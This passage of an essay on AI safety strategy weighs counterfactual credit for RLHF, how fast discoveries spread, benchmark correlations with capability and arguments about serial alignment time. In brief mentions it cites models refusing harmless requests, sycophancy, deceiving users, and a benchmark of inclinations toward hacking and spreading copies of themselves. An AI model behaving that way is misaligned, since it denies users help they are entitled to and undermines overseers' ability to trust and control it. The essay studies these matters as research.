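Christiano also objected that the same reasoning could credit billions of dollars of AI investment to each of several causes: OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models, and the surprising effectiveness of the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. He complained that the sources of variation in investment must add up to 100 per cent, "not 100000%".

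He later conceded part of this. When causes are independent, their variances add, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A $10 billion effect from ChatGPT is therefore more plausible than it first looks.

Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total when several inputs were each necessary. Suppose ChatGPT needed transformers, fast chips, Microsoft's money and RLHF, and would have flopped if any one had been missing. Removing any one of them would have prevented all $10 billion that investors spent, so the four effects sum to $40 billion. Each estimate is correct, but it is a mistake to add them together or read them as shares of the blame.

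Christiano's objection is still a useful check on whether a cause was necessary. If supervised training was a good substitute, ChatGPT didn't need RLHF, and the effect of RLHF is only the difference between the two methods.

Experiments on training methods show the same double counting as the ChatGPT example. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicts training 21.7 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Removing one improvement can also take away part of what the others contribute, so crediting each inventor with the full separate gain counts some of the same gain more than once.

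### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano always expected others to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thought developing it early was valuable because work on harder alignment problems could then start sooner. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was motivated by safety. Teams with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence, but Habryka said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano and his colleagues had published the method in 2017, so rivals had left it unused for five years. That is evidence against the view that others would soon have done the same work. But it also fits Christiano's explanation that there was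 little commercial reason to use RLHF until language models were good enough to sell.

Another commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, its effect must have been neutral. Christiano replied that by the same reasoning, scaling up language models would be neutral too, and that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner.

A discovery moves the date by roughly *f* × *L*, where *L* is how much later somebody else would have made it and *f* is the fraction of the field's progress in the meantime that couldn't have happened without it. For example, if 5 per cent of progress depends on the discovery, the date moves by about 18 days if a rival would have made it a year later, and by about one day if the rival was three weeks behind.

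*L* is likely to be short when the next step is obvious, several companies can afford it and customers are waiting, and long when the discovery requires betting on an unfashionable idea or running an experiment that few can pay for. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas look modest in small experiments and prove their value only in large ones, which leaves few organisations able to find them.

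Part of the gain may also disappear before advanced AI arrives. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an *overhang*, unused potential that people can later take up quickly. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then rushed to invest once they learned what the models could do. He expected this and similar effects to cancel most of the delay.

### How long discoveries stay exclusive

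*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses the "shelf life" of a discovery, which depends partly on how long another party takes to find the same thing independently. The report estimates that some discoveries give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. Many of the most important discoveries are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

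Companies copy one another fast. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek replicated it within a few months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that several companies did so, sometimes with several times less computing power. It also repeats hearsay that Anthropic needed only about two weeks, though Anthropic may already have been working on the idea. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although it knew only the outline of the method. The team's program scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

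But once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, its rivals could spend money on building them without the risk that the whole idea was a dead end. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. A replication lag of four months therefore doesn't mean that someone else would have independently invented them four months later, and *L* may have been much longer.

Fast copying can even increase a discovery's effect on the date, because the whole field can build on it. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models competitive innovation and predicts that progress at the frontier speeds up when participants can see the best existing solution. Those who can't see it have to surpass it without knowing how it works. A researcher who shares a discovery only within their company will probably move the date less than one who publishes it.

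Comparisons of whole models have the same limitation, since the followers all had a leader to learn from. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. In October it put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) attributed the speed of Chinese companies partly to genuine innovation, and partly to training on American models' outputs and to possible theft of trade secrets. Without the American companies, only the innovation would have contributed to that speed.

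*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that if leading companies keep their improvements secret, smaller developers could catch up much more slowly, though they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

### A few large ideas and many small ones

If most progress came from a handful of inventions, a few people would have moved the date a lot and nearly everyone else hardly at all. Gundlach and colleagues found something like this for the efficiency of pretraining up to 2023. They estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of that gain, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data brought the total to 88 per cent. Most of the other improvements they tested each raised efficiency by a factor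 of less than 1.5.

Gundlach and colleagues reached these shares by extrapolating from tiny models to training runs more than ten thousand times larger, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns against relying too much on a single study that does this. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than anything they tested. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the methods and data of different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two studies' results are compatible because the transformer dates from 2017, before the period Patel and Han covered. After that one very large invention, much of the progress seems to have come from the slow work of collecting and filtering text,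 which many people can do.

Converting a minor technique's benefit into time can overstate how far it moves the date. Epoch AI guesses that better software reduces the computing power needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a technique that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 1.5 is equivalent to 64 days of software progress. At the fiftyfold rate it is equivalent to 38 days, and at the twofold rate to seven months. The date would move that far only if software were the sole source of progress and nobody else ever found the technique.

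Computing power was the larger source of progress in the period for which there are good data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. More computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Progress shared across the field had the same effect as 7.5 times as much computing power, while the computing power behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold. Developers also had useful secret techniques, but these mattered most for making small models cheap. The study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates for some proprietary ones, so it may not describe 2026 well.

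If the pattern still holds, it strengthens Habryka's case for looking at money, because someone who persuades investors to buy more chips may move the date further than someone who invents a typical training method. Most researchers would probably have a small direct effect, with a slight chance of a large one that they couldn't recognise in advance.

### An excuse that everybody can use

In a forum discussion about whether people worried about AI should avoid capabilities research, one commenter guessed that losing a fifth of all capabilities researchers would slow AI by only 5 to 10 per cent, and that one bright doctoral student staying away would have "about zero" effect.

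Suppose there are 10,000 such researchers and advanced AI is ten years off. If 2,000 of them leave, it arrives six months to a year later, an average delay of two to four hours per person. That is close to zero, but if those 2,000 people each treat it as zero and stay in the field, together they will bring advanced AI six months to a year closer. Another commenter noted that treating such small individual effects as zero would also mean dismissing nearly everyone's work on alignment.

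The excuse that someone else would have made the discovery anyway can be true of each person but false of the group. Suppose two laboratories are about to make the same discovery in the same month, and nobody else would make it for three years. If only one stops, the discovery still comes that month, but if both stop, it comes three years later. They would have to agree to stop, which is why the pacing proposals of 2026 depend on rivals accepting the same limits.

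Replaceability also has to apply equally to the benefits and harms of a piece of work. Habryka recalled RLHF researchers arguing that their work probably wouldn't happen without them, which makes it hard to say afterwards that its commercial effects were bound to happen anyway. If somebody else would have developed RLHF two years later, Christiano and his colleagues brought forward both the products and the safety research that built on it. Whether that was good on balance depends on the effects that the products and the research each had in those two years.

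## How is the differential test used to choose AI safety work?

The critics and defenders of RLHF were judging completed work, but funders and researchers choosing projects have to make the same judgement in advance. The usual test is to estimate how much a project would advance safety and general capabilities beyond what the field would produce anyway. A project passes if it would advance safety more than capabilities.

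The invented field from the earlier example produces 5 units of safety and 100 of capabilities a year, so a project in that field passes the test if it produces more than 1 unit of safety for every 20 of capabilities. A project that produces 1 unit of safety for every 10 of capabilities would pass easily, even though most of its output would be capabilities.

### Capabilities externalities

A researcher can improve a model's score on a safety measure by making the whole model more capable, or can improve the score while leaving the model's other capabilities unchanged. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call the extra general capability a *capabilities externality*. They want safety researchers at least to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and they advise more cautious researchers to avoid these externalities as far as possible.

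Their main reason is that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if a criminal directs it or its operators lose control. It can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. They also note that many other people already work on advancing capabilities. Avoiding externalities is also better than using the simple ratio because a project can improve safety relative to capabilities and still leave less time for research that has to be done step by step.

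Some popular safety goals do badly on this test. Training a model on users' preferences makes it more capable, because users prefer capable models. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on calibration and honesty instead.

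They ask researchers to measure a new method's effect on both the safety goal and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything the system saw in training. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a method that only improves accuracy makes a model no safer than it would have become by default. But some methods improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy much, and these pass the test.

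One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study the most serious problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can already study many important problems, and can let others build the stronger models and then use them. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* offers some evidence. It used a language model to score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7 per cent needed the most advanced models of their day for their central result, though stronger models helped with another 32.9 per cent. Among the most cited papers, 7.3 per cent needed the most advanced models.

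These figures are evidence against the claim that safety research in general has to wait for frontier models, though they cover only published work and so leave out any studies nobody attempted because the models weren't good enough. The claim is more plausible for methods of supervising untrusted AI, which are hard to test on a model too weak to cause trouble.

Some research teams argue that their good motives justify racing to build advanced AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They take more seriously the worry that safety work will make people overconfident and lead them to release systems sooner, but they think this is mainly a danger for later, since many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort.

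### How the Safetywashing study worked

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) examined whether popular *benchmarks*, standard tests for comparing models, measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capabilities as progress in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that benchmark, then

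capabilities score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂.

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the table. It ranged from 4.85 for the most capable model to −7.56 for the least capable.

Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with the safest model first, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 0.9.

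For comparison, American students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Well-calibrated confidence | 0.96 |
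| QuALITY | Reliable answers about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Resistance to misleading test questions | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people like | 0.79 |
| RMS calibration error | Well-calibrated confidence | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
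| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For the two calibration measures, the comparison is with accuracy on a single test and not with the combined capabilities score.

Around half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, and a benchmark's subject matter was a poor predictor of whether it did. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both concern resistance to hostile inputs, but ANLI's correlation with capability is 0.82 and that of the jailbreak tests is −0.31. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of behaviour. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, which is a kind of knowledge,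 while MACHIAVELLI tests how a model behaves in a game. They advise researchers to measure the correlation each time and not rely on such distinctions.

### What a correlation does and does not show

If a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a company can raise its score just by training a larger model, so a higher score is poor evidence of additional safety work. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. Work on other problems mostly makes a solution arrive sooner, as Edison's work did for the light bulb, but that can still matter if a dangerous system would otherwise arrive before the solution.

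A high correlation doesn't show that research on the benchmark increases capabilities, because the study compared models, not the effects of projects. A researcher could take a single model and make it less prone to repeat misconceptions without making it better at anything else. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can solve the problem, but they don't expect people to keep to such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They note that Google DeepMind used a set of BBQ questions as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that set only for comparison. Scores on the set had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

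A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero. WMDP's strongly negative correlation means that it tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does, but in reverse, because models that know more biology also know more dangerous biology. This danger gets worse by default, which is a good reason for a funder to consider it.

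The results can also differ by type of model. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation was −0.37 for chat models but 0.31 for base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. So a correlation from 2024 is only a starting point for judging a grant in late 2026.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The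 right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model might miss it because of prejudice or just bad reasoning.

Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. They also found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a funder who looks only at refusals could reward a model for being unhelpful.

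"Safety" may not be a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found that one underlying factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation, while three explained 77 per cent. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' code to compare benchmarks that don't track capability, and found that many of them barely correlated with one another, except for three jailbreak tests.

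Small samples can produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. In a sample of seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records of agents' behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −0.64 to 0.02 when the sample was 18 models. The choice of metric also mattered, since on one benchmark a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models on the headline score.

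*PropensityBench* (2025) provides the most encouraging result for the differential test. It measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as hacking and spreading copies of themselves. Safety on this measure had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability. That leaves room for work that improves one without the other, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to do it.

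*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu et al., 2026) offers a checklist for designing better safety benchmarks. Until such benchmarks exist, a funder who estimates a project's effect on safety has to say which danger the estimate covers.

### Technologies to bring forward

The differential test can also identify technologies that somebody should build sooner. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues' *Differential technology development* turns Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments setting research priorities and regulations, and for philanthropic funders and companies. The paper distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. With coal power, carbon capture makes the power station less harmful, flood barriers protect people from the consequences and solar panels replace the coal. Governments already favour low-emission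 technologies, and the principle would extend this practice to fields such as synthetic biology and AI.

Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the Mohists of China's Warring States period may have been among the first to try emphasising defence. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a slogan, *defensive acceleration*, in the 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He favours air filtration and faster vaccines against pandemics, more secure software against hackers, and prediction markets and crowd-written fact checks against misinformation. He also prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, because he worries about governments or companies using AI to concentrate power.

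In 2025, researchers at Forethought applied the same reasoning to AI itself and wanted people to speed up three kinds of AI application. The first kind would help people understand what is happening, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems. The second would help rivals cooperate, for example by negotiating agreements or monitoring compliance with treaties. The third would address particular dangers by screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving information security or automating alignment research, though some people would count automating alignment research as capabilities work.

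People can give these tools a head start by collecting training data in advance, building usable interfaces and persuading companies to reserve computing power. One group can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require everyone's agreement. However, tools that help people coordinate could also help a small clique hold on to power.

A February 2026 proposal from Forethought adds restrictions on some kinds of AI training. Most plans for an international AI project would give it control of all training above some threshold of computing power, which would stop other developers from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous. Forethought's plan would give the project a monopoly only on training runs above the threshold that are aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered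 pathogens. Forethought lists automated AI research first because it could make progress too fast for anyone to manage, which was also Amodei's main concern in calling for a speed limit.

Companies could keep developing systems for uses such as cancer screening. Governments would also pay for what Forethought calls "artificial wisdom", meaning AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, finding agreements and teaching decision-makers quickly. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that meets a given standard. Countries outside the project would get many of the benefits, so they would have less reason to race.

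These capabilities are hard to separate. A commenter asked how anyone could clearly define AI that does AI research. The proposal's answer is that the law also punishes financial fraud without specifying every form it can take, and that only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs, so inspectors could watch them closely. Forethought accepts that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do something prohibited.

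The benchmark studies give another reason for doubt. If one score explains 71 per cent of the variation across twelve capability tests, a model that gives excellent policy advice will probably be good at much else, including parts of AI research. This isn't decisive, because the models in the study were all general-purpose, and developers might get a different result if they tried to build specialists. Chess programs, for example, are far better than any human at chess and can do nothing else. But nobody has shown that skill at policy advice can be separated from other abilities in the same way.

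### Who will pay for safety?

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that markets and existing institutions will supply enough of this technology, because they do so only when what he calls the "safety loop" works. The loop worked after the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, crashed three times in its first year. Passengers could see the danger, the Comet never recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The loop works badly when the harm falls on outsiders, takes decades to appear, is hard to measure or is spread across many people.

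If a chatbot invents court cases, a law firm using it will complain, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault. The future victims of a disease engineered with AI's help aren't the developer's customers, so they can't create the same incentive. Markets are therefore likely to pay for accurate answers and pleasant conversation, which are among the "safety" properties that rose with capability in Ren and colleagues' study. Charities and governments can usually add more by funding protections that customers aren't demanding.

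Nielsen thinks societies can build other incentives for safety, and that they have been getting better at it. They adopted leaded petrol and asbestos with little scrutiny, but have become much stricter about new technologies since about 1970. He suggests taxing risky products, perhaps to finance a venture fund for protective ones, and finding better ways to pay for things that benefit everybody. Forethought's advance purchases would similarly create customers where there are none.

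A critic of Forethought's 2025 proposal was more optimistic about markets, at least for some tools. The critic argued that politicians and business leaders already want better forecasts and that companies negotiating mergers would pay for help, so charitable effort should go mainly to automating research on AI safety and governance. Forethought's researchers answered that a tool could eventually arrive but still be too late, and that whoever is winning the AI race will want automated safety research too. A market for a tool is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of what a grant adds, but not to zero.

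Nielsen also questions whether anyone can tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might let governments influence people's thoughts. He has heard some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive and others call the same technology obviously offensive. He still thinks the category may be useful, but wants independent people with different views to reassess each line of work regularly, which is sensible for any grant that lasts several years.

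### Choosing between two grants

Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects to make a language model's confidence more trustworthy. The model attaches 90 per cent confidence to every answer but is right 70 per cent of the time. One team plans to make the model more accurate, while the other plans to bring its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

Both applications promise a better Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues explain why it tracks accuracy so closely by splitting it in two. If a model always states confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time,

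Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term measures calibration. The second term shrinks as an already fairly accurate model becomes more accurate. The *RMS calibration error* omits the second term and, in this simple case, is the gap between *p* and *c*.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
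| After the accuracy project | 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the calibration project | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

The accuracy project gets the better Brier score, even though it leaves the model just as overconfident as before. A charity that chose projects by Brier score would therefore fund a capabilities project and count it as safety work.

To apply the full test, the charity has to guess how much each project would add to capabilities and to safety. Suppose the accuracy project would produce 0.01 units of capabilities and 0.0002 of safety, since fewer wrong answers do prevent some accidents. In the invented field, this moves capabilities forward by 53 minutes and safety by 21, so safety loses about half an hour relative to capabilities. Suppose the calibration project would produce 0.004 units of safety, and 0.001 of capabilities because customers can do more with a model that shows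 when its answers are uncertain. This moves safety forward by seven hours and capabilities by five minutes. The calibration project would fail the test only if its effect on capabilities were eighty times the guess, so the charity doesn't need a precise estimate.

The charity should then find out whether a company would do the calibration work anyway. Ren and colleagues found that calibration was worse in chat models than in base models, which suggests commercial training wasn't fixing this in 2024. The charity would have to check whether the same is true of current models. If there is a three in four chance that a company is about to do the same work, the expected gain falls from about seven hours to less than two, which is still better than the accuracy project.

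That is enough to choose between these two applications, but not enough to justify paying for either. Better calibration helps when a model is honestly mistaken and a person can step in, but it does little against a model that deceives its users or a criminal who wants help with a pathogen. If the charity worries most about pathogens, it should compare the calibration project with work on DNA screening before funding it.

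## Is it enough that work advances safety more than capabilities?

The charity's calibration project passed the differential test because it moved safety forward by seven hours and capabilities by five minutes. Researchers at AI companies sometimes defend much larger projects in the same way, saying that the work speeds up AI but speeds up alignment more, so it is good on balance. They assume that enough safety work can always make up for lost time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for studying the theory of aligning superhuman AI, disputed that assumption in 2022. He thought most research defended on these grounds did more harm than good.

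### Nine tenths finished, and a year too late

Soares supposed that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thought it more realistic that this would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. This is *serial time*, the calendar time that work needs because its steps must happen in order.

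If advanced AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the four long pieces with a year to spare. Now suppose a project completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AI two years closer. The project does very well on the differential test because it has completed nine tenths of the alignment research. But AI now arrives after 24 years, a year before researchers can finish the four long pieces, and Soares calls the loss of those two years a death sentence.

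The differential test adds up safety work as if it were all interchangeable. But in Soares's model, alignment succeeds only if both kinds of safety work are finished in time, and extra work of one kind can't make up for a shortage of the other.

The model's result is less drastic when nobody knows when AI will arrive. Losing two years stops researchers from finishing the long pieces only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it was coming in 40 years, they still have enough time, and if it was coming in 20, they would not have finished even without the acceleration. If AI had a 4 per cent chance of arriving in each of those two years, the acceleration lowers the chance of finishing the long pieces by 8 percentage points.

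Parallel work can sometimes make up for that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers have a 40 per cent chance of finishing the serial work in time and an independent 50 per cent chance of finishing the parallel work, which gives them a 20 per cent chance of finishing both. If the acceleration cuts the first chance to 32 per cent, the project must raise the second to 62.5 per cent to break even. But if the parallel work already had a 90 per cent chance, the project would have to raise it to an impossible 112.5 per cent. So the argument depends on which kind of work is more likely to be unfinished at the end, and Soares was confident that it was the serial kind.

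### What makes research serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying the mind of an AI that already exists. If researchers had good tools for looking inside it, enough of them could work out what it was thinking by each studying a different part. Most observation of how current systems behave can be divided up in the same way.

As examples of serial work, he cites general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He doubts that anyone could have produced either without spending several years rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields can also grow up around slightly wrong concepts. The first generation of researchers develops the technical tools, and a second generation, young enough to see the problem afresh, uses those tools to replace the concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join,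 and even 25 years seemed fast to him.

He therefore made an exception for *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in any reasoning system. This research might advance capabilities too, but he thought its alignment progress was much more serial. The people doing it were also less likely to publish record-breaking systems, and mainstream AI researchers were paying little attention to it. He warned in a footnote that unusual research probably won't bring AI closer, but that if it does, it may do so by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

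### Objections from engineering and from partial success

One commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples were theoretical, and that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as the rapid technological progress of wartime shows. A defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that once somebody has invented a framework, thousands of engineers can help fill it in. This reply depends on the claim that a framework is missing, which many people who train language models for a living would reject.

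Another commenter asked whether building AI also has long serial steps. If it does, those steps determine when AI arrives, and a researcher who does capabilities work that can run in parallel hardly brings that date closer. The commenter guessed that Soares would say few such steps remained because existing methods might be enough. Later events have tended to support that answer. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, observes in *What just happened?* (2026) that AI has come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The remaining serial steps in capabilities may be mostly physical, such as building chip factories and power stations.

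A complete theory of alignment may also be unnecessary. If researchers have practical methods that work on present systems, those systems can help them align slightly more capable ones, and so on. One commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". The methods have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, which probably requires developers to agree not to build systems they can't yet align. AI labour would then make up for some of the time that human researchers lack.

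Some serial work can't begin until a certain model exists. A commenter gave an example from *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work internally. People can't make much sense of the features that small networks learn from images of handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand those in large networks trained on photographs. Suppose that a vital line of research needs such a model to start and then takes five years. If a project brings both the model and dangerous AI forward by a year, the researchers have as much time to finish as before. For this kind of work, the date of dangerous AI matters less than how long after the model it arrives.

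### Putting a price on time

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on existential risk, asked Soares how large the effects were. He pointed out that nearly everything people do affects the date of advanced AI a little, and that other effects, such as changing the attitudes of those who will build it, may often be larger. He also thought the date was the wrong thing to measure, because it matters less than how long humanity has between understanding the basic shape of the systems that will lead to general AI and facing strong superintelligence. He guessed that each doubling of this interval could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future.

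If the interval is four years, a project that shortens it by three months removes about 0.09 of a doubling, which by his guess reduces the future's value by 0.05 to 0.09 per cent. The 4.4 days in the earlier calculation of Christiano's effect would reduce it by 0.002 to 0.004 per cent. By comparison, the imaginary company's safety test added 1.1 per cent. On these numbers, the benefit of a good safety project easily outweighs the loss of a few days, but a tiny safety benefit does not outweigh it, even if the project's ratio of safety to capabilities is excellent.

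Cotton-Barratt thought people might lengthen the interval by keeping the systems in use close to the best that anyone could build, which would leave fewer surprises. Another commenter asked why capabilities research would do this, since it could equally make both ends of the interval come sooner. A third expected the interval to be negative. For example, if superintelligence came out of a process resembling evolution, people would build it before they understood what it was made of, so there would be no interval to lengthen.

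### Conjecture's curve

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the alignment company Conjecture, makes a broader case against acceleration. It is addressed to people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 per cent, and it rejects two arguments for advancing capabilities: that somebody else would soon do the same work, and that progress now prevents a dangerous jump later.

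Conjecture answered the first excuse with a graph of capabilities growing exponentially, alongside a second curve that starts slightly higher. The gap between the curves widens, and the higher one reaches the first lethal AI much sooner. Conjecture concluded that a small early push could have large effects later.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that the push in the graph wasn't small. It removed between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe, so it represented as much progress as the whole field would make in that time. If capabilities follow

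*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(*kt*)

and a discovery multiplies them by *m*, every later milestone arrives (ln *m*)/*k* years sooner. With capabilities doubling every year, a discovery that doubles them brings each milestone forward by one year, whether the milestone was two years away or twenty. The gap between the curves grows when we measure capabilities, but not when we measure time.

A discovery worth one year of progress makes all later dates exactly one year earlier whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, even if growth isn't exponential. Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, and gave the example of $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20 per cent a year. That becomes $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money stays the same fraction of the total.

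The essay is more persuasive about incentives. Investors, journals and the press reward capabilities much more than alignment, and any group can advance capabilities without asking the others. People will therefore find plausible reasons to advance them even if there are no good ones, so Conjecture wants the case for acceleration to be overwhelming before anybody acts on it. Shah said this didn't match his experience at DeepMind or his previous workplace, and he expected many alignment researchers to feel more social pressure to work on safety than on capabilities. Both could be right about their own surroundings, but neither observation shows how much a particular project is worth.

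### One year lost, half a year regained

Christiano, whose defence of RLHF the essay had criticised, replied in its comments. He argued that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. If AI looks a year more advanced today, he thought it plausible that dangerous AI would arrive only half a year sooner. The world then loses a year of the early period but gets half a year back in the late one. If late years are twice as valuable as early ones, the result is

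−1 + (½ × 2) = 0,

and the acceleration does no net harm.

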